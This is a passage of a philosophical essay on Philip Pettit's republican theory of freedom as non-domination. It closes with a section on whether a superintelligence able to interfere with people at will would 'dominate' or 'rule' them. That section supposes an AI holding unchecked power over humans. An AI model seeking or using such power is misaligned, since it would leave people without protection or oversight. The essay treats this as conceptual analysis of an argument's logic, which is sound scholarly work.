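Pettit accepts a stricter standard for "freedom". A theory of freedom has to respect enough of what people take for granted about it, or it will "change the subject". For example, people assume that freedom is different from happiness, and that adding a significantly different option increases freedom. More than one theory can meet this standard, so a good theory must also explain why freedom matters.

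Pettit compares theories of freedom by asking three things about whatever makes a choice unfree: whether it must block an option completely, whether it must affect the option the person prefers, and whether it must give another agent control. The possible answers produce eight theories. Pettit discusses those of Hobbes, Berlin and the republicans, and thinks all three respect ordinary talk about freedom more or less well. He prefers the republican theory because it makes freedom more demanding and so potentially more important.

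Pettit uses the same reasoning against some economists, citing Amartya Sen's criticism that they fail to distinguish freedom of choice from the satisfaction of preferences. If the two were the same, prisoners could become free by learning to like prison. Economists' definitions of power also differ on whether having a capacity is enough, since some require only an ability to impose penalties and others require that someone actually changes what they do.

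Pettit's standard applies to "freedom", and his theory depends much less on the word "domination". He and John Braithwaite wrote about "dominion" in 1990, he used "antipower" in 1996, and he settled on "non-domination" in 1997. *Digital Domination* gives "arbitrary power" and "alien control" as other names for the same condition. A republican could give up the word and keep the theory. Shapiro, following the philosopher Gerald MacCallum, also thinks that what matters in debates about freedom is what people can and can't do, whatever words we use to describe it.

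Changing a word's meaning can weaken the moral judgements that usually go with it. Defining "theft" to include borrowing a pen without asking doesn't make the borrower a criminal. "Domination" brings to mind slavery and tyranny, which people rightly resent. When a definition extends the word to a devoted carer or a fleet that sails away, that resentment doesn't automatically carry over. Someone has to show that the people in the new case have a similar complaint.

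Pettit partly does this by reserving the serious complaint for power over people's basic liberties. This would excuse the persuasive man who could talk you into a bad haircut, but it wouldn't excuse leaving the bedridden man with nobody to check on his carer, which seems right.

Other theorists think republicans have misunderstood what was bad about slavery and tyranny. Callum Zavos MacRae argues that the complaint against them was always about unequal status. On this view, two equally matched gunslingers depend on each other's will but neither dominates the other, which is probably what most people would say. Michael Thompson thinks republicans focus too much on forms of domination that relied on violence. He would also count a worker as dominated if he takes any meaningless job because he has learned to despise "slackers", and ordinary speakers might well disagree about that. MacRae and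 Thompson each keep part of what people associate with the word, so its ordinary meaning can't show which of them is right.

### From "could" to "will"

An argument can go wrong by using "dominate" in two senses. For example:

1. A superintelligence could interfere with people at will, and nobody could stop it.
2. Anything that can do this dominates people.
3. So a superintelligence would dominate people.
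4. Anything that dominates people rules them.
5. So a superintelligence would rule people.

The argument needs steps 2 and 4 to be true in the same sense of "dominate", and they aren't. On the republican definition, step 2 is true but step 4 is false, because the machine might have the power to rule people and never use it. For the same reason, step 2 is false in the everyday sense of subduing people, though step 4 is roughly true. Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence avoids this mistake, since he objects to the machine's power whether or not it rules anyone.

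People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a machine doesn't dominate people because it has never given anyone an order. That conclusion may be true in the everyday sense, but it doesn't answer a republican, who wants to know what would happen if the machine started giving orders.

We would need evidence about a machine's aims, and about how it behaves when nobody can stop it, to infer what it will do from what it could do. The republican definition can't replace that evidence, because republicans designed it so that whether it applies doesn't depend on what the evidence shows. One way to avoid both mistakes is to rewrite step 3 as "people would be at a superintelligence's mercy". This wording makes clear that the machine might never give an order, but that people would have no protection if it did.
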